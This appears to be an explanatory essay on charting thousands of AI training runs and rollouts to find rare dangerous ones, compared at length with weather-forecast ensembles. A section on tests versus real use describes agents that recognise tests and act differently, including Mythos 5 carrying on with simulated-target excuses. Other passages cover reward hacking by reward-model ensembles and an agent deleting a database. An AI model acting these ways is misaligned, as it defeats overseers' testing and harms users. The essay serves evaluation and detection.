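It is better to draw the ordinary runs in pale grey, with the worst five on top in a strong colour. The engineer should rank runs by their worst value on a measure of harm, not by their average score. If eight runs are dangerous, highlighting five will leave the other three in grey, so the chart should also show how many runs went beyond a chosen limit.

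A functional boxplot tries to find the unusual runs automatically. It applies the idea of an ordinary boxplot to whole curves, in three steps:

1. The software ranks the curves from the most central to the least central.
2. It shades the area covered by the most central half.
3. It extends that area up and down by 1.5 times its height and marks any curve that goes outside the extended area as an outlier.

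Whether a brief failure stands out depends on how the runs are ranked. A strict method takes every pair of runs and checks whether a curve stays between them the whole time. A run that collapses even once fails this check for almost every pair, so it ranks near the bottom. But noisy curves cross so often that few pass the check for any pair, so many programs instead measure the share of time a curve spends between each pair. A run that collapses for only 2% of training can then rank in the central half. If it does, the shaded area stretches down to include the collapse, which makes the failure look typical.

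Functional boxplots also flag unusual runs, whether or not they are harmful. They can mark an exceptionally good agent as an outlier and miss a dangerous behavior that most of the agents share.

With 20,000 runs, a chart 1,000 pixels high averages 20 lines per row of pixels. The engineer can show most of the runs as a density on a logarithmic scale and draw perhaps the worst 20 as solid lines on top. A sorted list of the worst runs is even more useful. Each entry should give the seed, the checkpoint, the worst value and a link to the full record.

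Small multiples can still help if the engineer chooses the runs carefully. Twelve runs picked at random from 20,000 have only a 0.06% chance of including a particular bad one. Nylund and colleagues rank their maps by how much they differ from a reference map, then pick examples at even intervals from the most different to the least. This always includes the map that differs most, but that helps only if the measure of difference captures what went wrong.

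| Display | 20 runs | 200 runs | 20,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lines, worst ones in a strong colour | Clear | Clear if the rest are pale | Only the highlighted lines are readable |
| Small multiples | One chart for each run | A selection, including the worst | A selection, including the worst |
| Functional boxplot | Adds little | Useful, depending on the ranking method | May mark too many runs to inspect |
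| Density plot | Too few runs for a reliable curve | Can hide a single bad run | Hides a single bad run without a logarithmic scale or extra marks |
| Sorted list of the worst runs | Useful | Useful | Essential |

These recommendations rest mostly on arithmetic rather than tests with readers. Nylund and colleagues did not test their displays on readers either, so a chart that should work in theory may still confuse people.

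### When a number or an alarm works better

If an engineer already knows what a dangerous event looks like and can measure it, a program should look for it. For a warehouse robot, the program could flag every rollout with an impact above 500 newtons. It can check 20,000 rollouts as easily as 20 and examine each one separately.

The limit has to suit the number of people available to investigate. Twenty false alarms may be manageable once a month but not every hour. Raising the limit reduces false alarms but makes it easier to miss a real problem.

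Numbers are also better for comparing training procedures. Suppose one procedure produces three dangerous agents out of 200 and another produces six. The two spaghetti plots might look much the same, or one extreme line might make the first procedure look worse. The counts give failure rates of 1.5% and 3%, and a statistical test on them shows that two equally dangerous procedures would differ by at least this much about half the time. If the severity of the failures matters too, the engineer can add CVaR, the average of the worst outcomes.

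A plot is most useful for finding problems that nobody thought to measure. If ten runs all dip at the same training step, the cause may be a faulty batch of data or a change in the settings. An automatic check of only the final scores would miss the dip if the runs recovered. Engineers can have a program check every run, then plot the runs it flags alongside a random sample of the others.

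## Where does the comparison with weather forecasting fail?

If one of a weather centre's 50 lines shows a storm, a forecaster can take that as roughly a 2% chance of a storm. This works only because meteorologists design the runs so that their spread matches the uncertainty about the atmosphere, then check the results against the weather, so one bad line among 50 AI runs can't simply be read the same way.

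### How forecasters make the members

ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026), the manual for the centre's forecasting system, describes how the system makes the 50 altered members. Measurements of the atmosphere contain errors, so the system adds random noise of about the same size as those errors to the observations and works out the state of the atmosphere from the result. Doing this 50 times gives 50 slightly different starting states.

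If the noise covered every source of uncertainty, these states would be a reliable sample of what the atmosphere might really be like. ECMWF's experiments show that they aren't yet. About a billion numbers describe the model's atmosphere, and 50 random changes can easily miss the few combinations that grow quickly into large errors. The centre therefore searches for those combinations, called singular vectors, and adds them to the starting states. If the model turns a small change x into Mx after 48 hours, the search looks for the x with the largest value of

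(energy of Mx) / (energy of x).

The members also differ in their physics. The model cannot simulate every cloud or gust, so it uses approximate rules with 27 uncertain elements. Each member gets its own random values for these elements, centred on the standard values and varying across the map and over time.

### How they check the result

If an ensemble is well made, the observed weather should look like one more member. Suppose nine members each predict tomorrow's temperature. Sorting the predictions from coldest to warmest leaves ten slots for the observed temperature: one below all nine, eight between neighbours, and one above all nine. The observation is equally likely to fall into any slot, so over 1,000 forecasts each slot should receive about 100 observations.

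| Ensemble | Colder than all nine | Within their range | Warmer than all nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well made | 100 | 800 | 100 |
| Too narrow | 250 | 500 | 250 |
| Too cold | 20 | 580 | 400 |

Sorting an ensemble's 50 members by value creates 51 slots where the observed value can fall, including one below all the members and one above them. Even with a perfect ensemble, the observed value will fall in one of those two outer slots 2 times in 51, or about 4% of the time.

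This check isn't enough by itself. Nine temperatures picked at random from past years would pass it without predicting anything about tomorrow. Forecasters therefore also compare the ensemble's spread with its error:

spread-error ratio = √(average variance of the members) / √(average squared error of their mean).

Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2024) explain in *Huge Ensembles Part I* that the ratio of an ensemble's spread to the error of its mean should be 1 if the members are statistically indistinguishable from each other and from the real weather. If members typically lie 2°C from their mean but the mean is typically wrong by 3°C, the ratio is 0.67 and the ensemble is overconfident.

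### One future or many

The members of a weather ensemble are all guesses about the same atmosphere, and only one future will happen. Each AI run, however, is a real event. Each training seed produces an actual agent, and each rollout of a released agent is something that agent does.

| Lines on the chart | What one bad line in 50 suggests | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Weather members | A 2% chance of a storm | One storm or, more likely, none |
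| Training runs | The procedure produces a bad agent 2% of the time | The developer has one bad agent and 49 others |
| Rollouts of a released agent | The agent fails in 2% of its attempts | About 200 failures in every 10,000 attempts |

A storm that appears in only one of 50 forecast runs usually doesn't happen, but if an AI agent fails in one of 50 test runs, a company that uses it for 10,000 tasks a day should expect failures every day. The 2% failure rate is only a rough estimate, since one failure in 50 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.05% to 10.6%, but even the lowest of those rates would mean about five failures a day.

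Probabilities are in one respect easier to get from AI runs than from weather forecasts. An engineer who picks seeds arbitrarily and reports all of them has a fair random sample of the agents that the procedure can produce. Forecasters have no such sample because, as ECMWF points out, nobody knows the true distribution of errors in the starting state, which makes it hard even to define a random sample of them. ECMWF also chooses some of its perturbations because they grow fast.

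### Developers usually release one agent

A forecaster uses all 51 members of an ensemble, but a developer usually trains several agents and releases one. The spread across seeds describes the training procedure, and the released agent may be much better or worse than the spread suggests.

Suppose nine of ten agents fail in 0.1% of rollouts and the tenth fails in 10%. The average failure rate is 1.09%, but any one user will get an agent that fails in either 0.1% or 10% of rollouts.

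Developers also tend to release the agent with the best score rather than a random one. If the bad agent is bad because it found a shortcut that earns extra reward, its line will be at the top of the chart, and a developer who picks by score will release it every time instead of one time in ten.

Choosing well among trained agents is at least possible, because an agent stays the same from one rollout to the next. Good evidence about how it behaved earlier is also evidence about how it will behave later, as long as it gets similar tasks. ECMWF warns that forecasters can't do the same by finding the ensemble member that best matches the first 12 hours of weather and trusting it for the rest of the week, because a member's accuracy over those hours has little bearing on its accuracy after two days.

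The spread across seeds matters more to a developer who retrains often. If 2% of training runs produce a dangerous agent, a company that trains and releases a new agent every week without catching the bad ones has a 65% chance of releasing at least one dangerous agent within a year.

### Fewer limits and fewer observations

A weather model calculates how air moves, heats and cools, which limits how strange the worst line on a spaghetti plot can be. Individual runs can be wrong, but none can produce a hurricane over Paris tomorrow from a calm sky today.

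An agent's actions have no comparable limit. A language agent can do anything its tools and permissions allow, including things nobody has thought to plot. Engineers can impose some limits. If a warehouse robot's motors cannot push harder than 200 newtons, no line on a chart of pushing force will go higher, whatever the agent has learned. Such a limit is much harder to design for an agent that writes emails.

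Forecasters also find out quickly whether they were right. ECMWF runs its medium-range ensemble twice a day, or 730 times a year, and within 15 days forecasters can check each forecast against the observed weather around the world. If they give a 2% chance of a storm on 1,000 occasions, about 20 storms should follow, and if 60 follow, something is wrong with the ensemble.

An AI developer could try the same check by ranking the released agent's failure rate among those of agents trained from other seeds. But each release provides only one observation, so filling the chart would take decades, while forecasters can do it in weeks.

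Checking the predicted failure rate is more practical. If tests suggest that an agent fails once in 10,000 tasks, a million real tasks should contain about 100 failures. These failures are harder to find than a severe storm in a big city, because an agent that misleads a supplier may leave a record that looks like an ordinary successful deal. Any failures the developer misses make the tests look better than they were.

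### When all the runs agree

Forecasters have more confidence in a forecast when the lines on its spaghetti plot run close together. Ten training runs that agree can be much less reassuring, because they usually use the same data, reward and design, and so can share a flaw.

Developers train reward models, for example, on people's choices between pairs of answers, then use them to score a language model's answers during further training. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested whether combining several reward models prevents reward hacking. They pretrained five models that differed only in their seed, then trained each one five times, with different seeds, to score answers. This gave 25 reward models, and they repeated the process for three tasks and three model sizes.

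The 25 models looked almost interchangeable on held-out examples. For the largest size, three billion parameters, average accuracy was 71.4% at judging summaries of Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and 69.2% on helpful answers, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

The reward models disagreed much more when Eisenstein and colleagues used them to select answers. Two models from different pretraining runs, each picking the best of 16 answers, chose differently more than half the time on both tasks. Training a language model to score highly on one of the reward models reduced their agreement further.

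This is an example of underspecification, which D'Amour, Heller and colleagues describe in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it reliably produces models that do well on data like the training data, but does not determine how they behave on other data. A spaghetti plot of the models' test accuracy would show a tight bundle of lines, but we could learn very little from it about how the models behave outside the test.

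Combining reward models helps when they make different mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues used the largest reward models to pick the best of several summaries, then counted how often an even larger reward model scored the chosen summary higher than one written without this selection.

| Scored by | Share preferred |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Average of five from the same pretraining run | 87.3% |
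| Average of five from different pretraining runs | 90% |

The bigger model was trained on the same human choices, so it may have shared some of their flaws. A separate language model that was not trained on those choices also rated the ensembles' results higher, but it detected more reward hacking.

Averaging couldn't remove mistakes that the reward models shared, and Eisenstein and colleagues found five of these. About 8% of the answers in the human-rated data were lists, but after training with the ensemble, about 50% were. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, as did the amount of text copied from the original post. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which reduced the opportunities for error.

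Their charts of these changes are, in effect, spaghetti plots, with a dashed line for each reward model and a solid line for the ensemble. In the chart of summary length, every line climbs well above the typical length of the summaries that people had rated. A reader looking for one odd line would miss this problem, which is visible because the chart also marks that typical length. Adding a reference like this to a spaghetti plot takes little work and can expose a flaw that every run shares.

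Adding more runs cannot correct an error that all the runs share. Suppose an answer deserves a score of 2, and five reward models give it 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12. Their standard deviation is only 1.4, so they seem to agree well, but their mean of 10 is 8 too high. A hundred similar models would give a more precise estimate of 10. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble of reward models grows, the language model trained with it approaches the one that best fits the ensemble's average, including any shared error.

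Shared causes also make it much more likely that every run is bad. If each of five runs has an independent 10% chance of a flaw, all five will have it one time in 100,000. If there is also a 1% chance that the training data gives the flaw to every run, the probability rises to

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 1%,

which is about 1,000 times as high.

Shared errors are also more dangerous in AI training than in weather forecasting. The atmosphere doesn't change in response to a weather model's errors, but a language model in training gets rewarded for moving towards any answer that scores too highly, so it can end up giving answers that all the reward models misjudge in the same way. Eisenstein and colleagues note that ensembles estimate their own uncertainty well for borderline cases but badly for examples far from the training data.

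These experiments used small models by today's standards, and they varied the reward models' seeds, not the agents'. But the lesson probably applies even more strongly to ordinary seed comparisons, where every agent has the same reward. If that reward favors a shortcut, all the agents may learn to take it. To find such flaws, engineers need runs that differ in their data, reward or design. Changing the data alone may not be enough, because the safety failures of Chang and colleagues' models were highly correlated even with different data recipes.

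### When tests differ from real use

A weather forecast starts from measurements of the atmosphere it is meant to predict, but tests of an AI agent usually run in a simulation on made-up tasks. Real users may ask for things the tests never included.

The agent may also notice that it is in a test and behave differently. Suppose an agent does something harmful in 1% of tasks that it takes to be real, but never when it suspects a test. If it recognises a share a of its test tasks, and takes all real tasks to be real, the failure rate in testing is

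(1 − a) × 1%.

| Share of tests the agent recognises | Failure rate in tests | Rollouts needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 299 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 99% | 0.01% | 29,956 |
| 100% | 0 | No number is enough |

The failure rate in real use is 1% in every row. In the last row, an engineer could plot a million harmless runs and still learn nothing about that rate. Training models from more seeds wouldn't help if all the models learn to recognise the tests.

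An agent that suspects it is being tested might instead do more harm than it would in a situation it believes to be real. In the UK AI Security Institute's replays, Mythos 5 often justified carrying on with poor arguments that its target was simulated. The engineer therefore can't assume that real use will be worse than the tests by some fixed factor.

An AI model may behave differently when it is being tested, whereas the atmosphere behaves the same whether or not anyone measures it. This is probably the hardest difference to deal with, because a better chart cannot correct for it.

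### Weather ensembles have shared errors too

Weather ensembles can also understate uncertainty. All 51 members of ECMWF's ensemble use the same basic model, and varying 27 elements of its physics cannot correct an error elsewhere in the model. ECMWF also warns that a randomly perturbed ensemble can have a small spread either because the weather is unusually predictable or because the perturbations missed the direction in which the error will grow. An engineer who sees ten overlapping learning curves faces the same ambiguity.

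This reply is fair, and it weakens the claim that agreement is meaningful in weather but meaningless in AI. Weather forecasting differs in how forecasters find and correct their errors. Besides checking each new forecast, ECMWF reruns its current model for dates in the past 20 years, with 11 members per run. These reruns show how the model usually behaves at a given time of year, which helps forecasters calibrate today's forecast and recognise an unusual one. Meteorologists can also compare ensembles from different centres, whose models don't all have the same flaws.

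AI developers could similarly write down the failure rate that their tests predict before each release, then compare it with the rate they find in use. After twenty releases they would know whether their tests tend to be too optimistic, though they would still know little about failures too rare to have happened.

AI engineers also have an advantage over forecasters because they can rerun the real system. They can restore an agent to the moment before it failed and let it continue as often as necessary, as the UK AI Security Institute did with Mythos 5. Forecasters can only rerun a model of the atmosphere, so they can't go back to the night before the storm of October 1987, change the wind slightly and see what the real atmosphere does.

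Suppose an agent deletes a database in one of 5,000 rollouts. From that single case, the engineer can only place the failure rate between about 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 900. The engineer then restarts the agent 1,000 times from the step before the deletion, and it deletes the database again in 400 of them. Deletion was therefore common from that step, and the rare part was reaching it, which in this case happened after a misleading error message. If correcting the message reduces the deletions from 400 to 5, the engineer has also identified the cause.

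To replay a run, the engineer needs a saved copy of the environment as well as the agent. If the agent emailed a real person, the engineer can't rerun that exchange to find out how the person would have answered a different email. Replays also start from a known failure, so the engineer needs another way to find the first bad run, which could be a spaghetti plot.

### Weather models with several training runs

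Some weather forecasts now come from neural networks trained on past weather. Because a network can run much faster than a physics model, researchers can include far more forecasts in an ensemble. They also train several networks from different random starting weights and include forecasts from each, so training runs become part of the ensemble.

Mahesh and colleagues trained 34 networks in this way. Each one predicts the weather six hours ahead, then starts the next six hours from its own prediction, up to 15 days. The spread of the forecasts stopped growing at about 29 networks, so they used 29. That number is sensible for estimating ordinary spread, but it can still miss rare faults. If one seed in 20 produced a particular fault, there would be a 23% chance that none of the 29 networks had it.

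Mahesh and colleagues found that when all 29 networks started from the same state, their forecasts were too similar in the first few days, because different seeds do not account for errors in the measurements. When they varied only the starting state of one network, the forecasts were too similar at three to five days. Combining both methods worked better, though most forecasts were still too similar early on. Similarly, training an AI agent with many seeds covers randomness in training but not uncertainty about what its users will ask for.

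*Huge Ensembles Part II* (Mahesh, Collins and colleagues, 2024) then ran each of the 29 networks from 256 starting states for every day of summer 2023, the hottest on record at the time. Each day's ensemble had 7,424 members and took 45 minutes on 256 graphics processors.

The extra members were most useful for extremes. On 23 August 2023, heat and humidity in Kansas City combined to feel like 43°C. In forecasts made ten days earlier, none of the 50 members of ECMWF's ensemble matched both the temperature and the humidity, but some members of the huge ensemble did. The huge ensemble also gave more precise probabilities. For one forecast of extreme heat in Shreveport, Louisiana, a 58-member version gave a probability of 17%, with a 95% interval from 8.6% to 28%. All 7,424 members gave 18%, with an interval from 17.1% to 18.9%. But on a standard score for forecasts of all kinds of weather,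 the huge ensemble improved on the small one by less than about 5%.

Over the whole summer, ECMWF's ensemble had no member as warm as the observed temperature in 3.5% of warm cases. The huge ensemble had a warm enough member in the vast majority of those. In another 0.32% of cases, only the huge ensemble had no member warm enough. Part of the huge ensemble's advantage comes from its size, because the observed temperature would exceed the warmest member of even a perfect 50-member ensemble one time in 51, and more often if only warm cases are counted.

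But ten days ahead, about 1% of observed values still counted as outside the huge ensemble's range under a strict test, which required roughly three members beyond the observed value on each side. A perfect ensemble of 7,424 members would have failed that test less than one time in 1,000. The members evidently share some errors, which running more of them doesn't remove.

Google DeepMind uses fewer networks. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes FGN, which has four separately trained networks. Each produces 14 forecasts, which differ because the network receives new random numbers at every step. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system for cyclones that also uses four networks and has a standard and a large version.

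| Ensemble | Networks | Forecasts from each | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huge ensemble | 29 | 256 | 7,424 |
| FGN | 4 | 14 | 56 |
| Cyclone system, standard | 4 | 12 or 13 | 50 |
| Cyclone system, large | 4 | 250 | 1,000 |

FGN's spread closely matched its error. Its forecasts of the most extreme 0.01% of temperatures were as useful for deciding whether to take precautions as those of GenCast, Google DeepMind's previous model, and its forecasts of equally extreme winds were more useful. According to the cyclone paper's abstract, quoted in the newsletter post *WeatherNext*, 1,000 members capture rare events better than 50. But each network produces 250 of those members, so a flaw in one could affect a quarter of the lines.

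Alet and colleagues report that, during the development of FGN, one training seed produced a network that made several unstable forecasts. They found the fault in spectra averaged over a year of forecasts. A spectrum shows how much of a forecast's variation occurs at each scale, from continents down to small local features.

A mean can expose a rare failure if the failure is enormous on the scale being measured. Suppose a normal forecast has 1 unit of fine detail and an unstable one has 1,000. If one forecast in 100 is unstable, the mean rises from 1 to about 11, which is easy to notice. But if an agent's score can't fall below 0, a rare complete failure barely lowers the mean.

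Alet and colleagues removed the faulty network, trained a replacement with a new seed and checked that it behaved normally. That makes sense when people will rely on the forecasts. By reporting the failure, they also warned others that the same training procedure can produce a faulty network.
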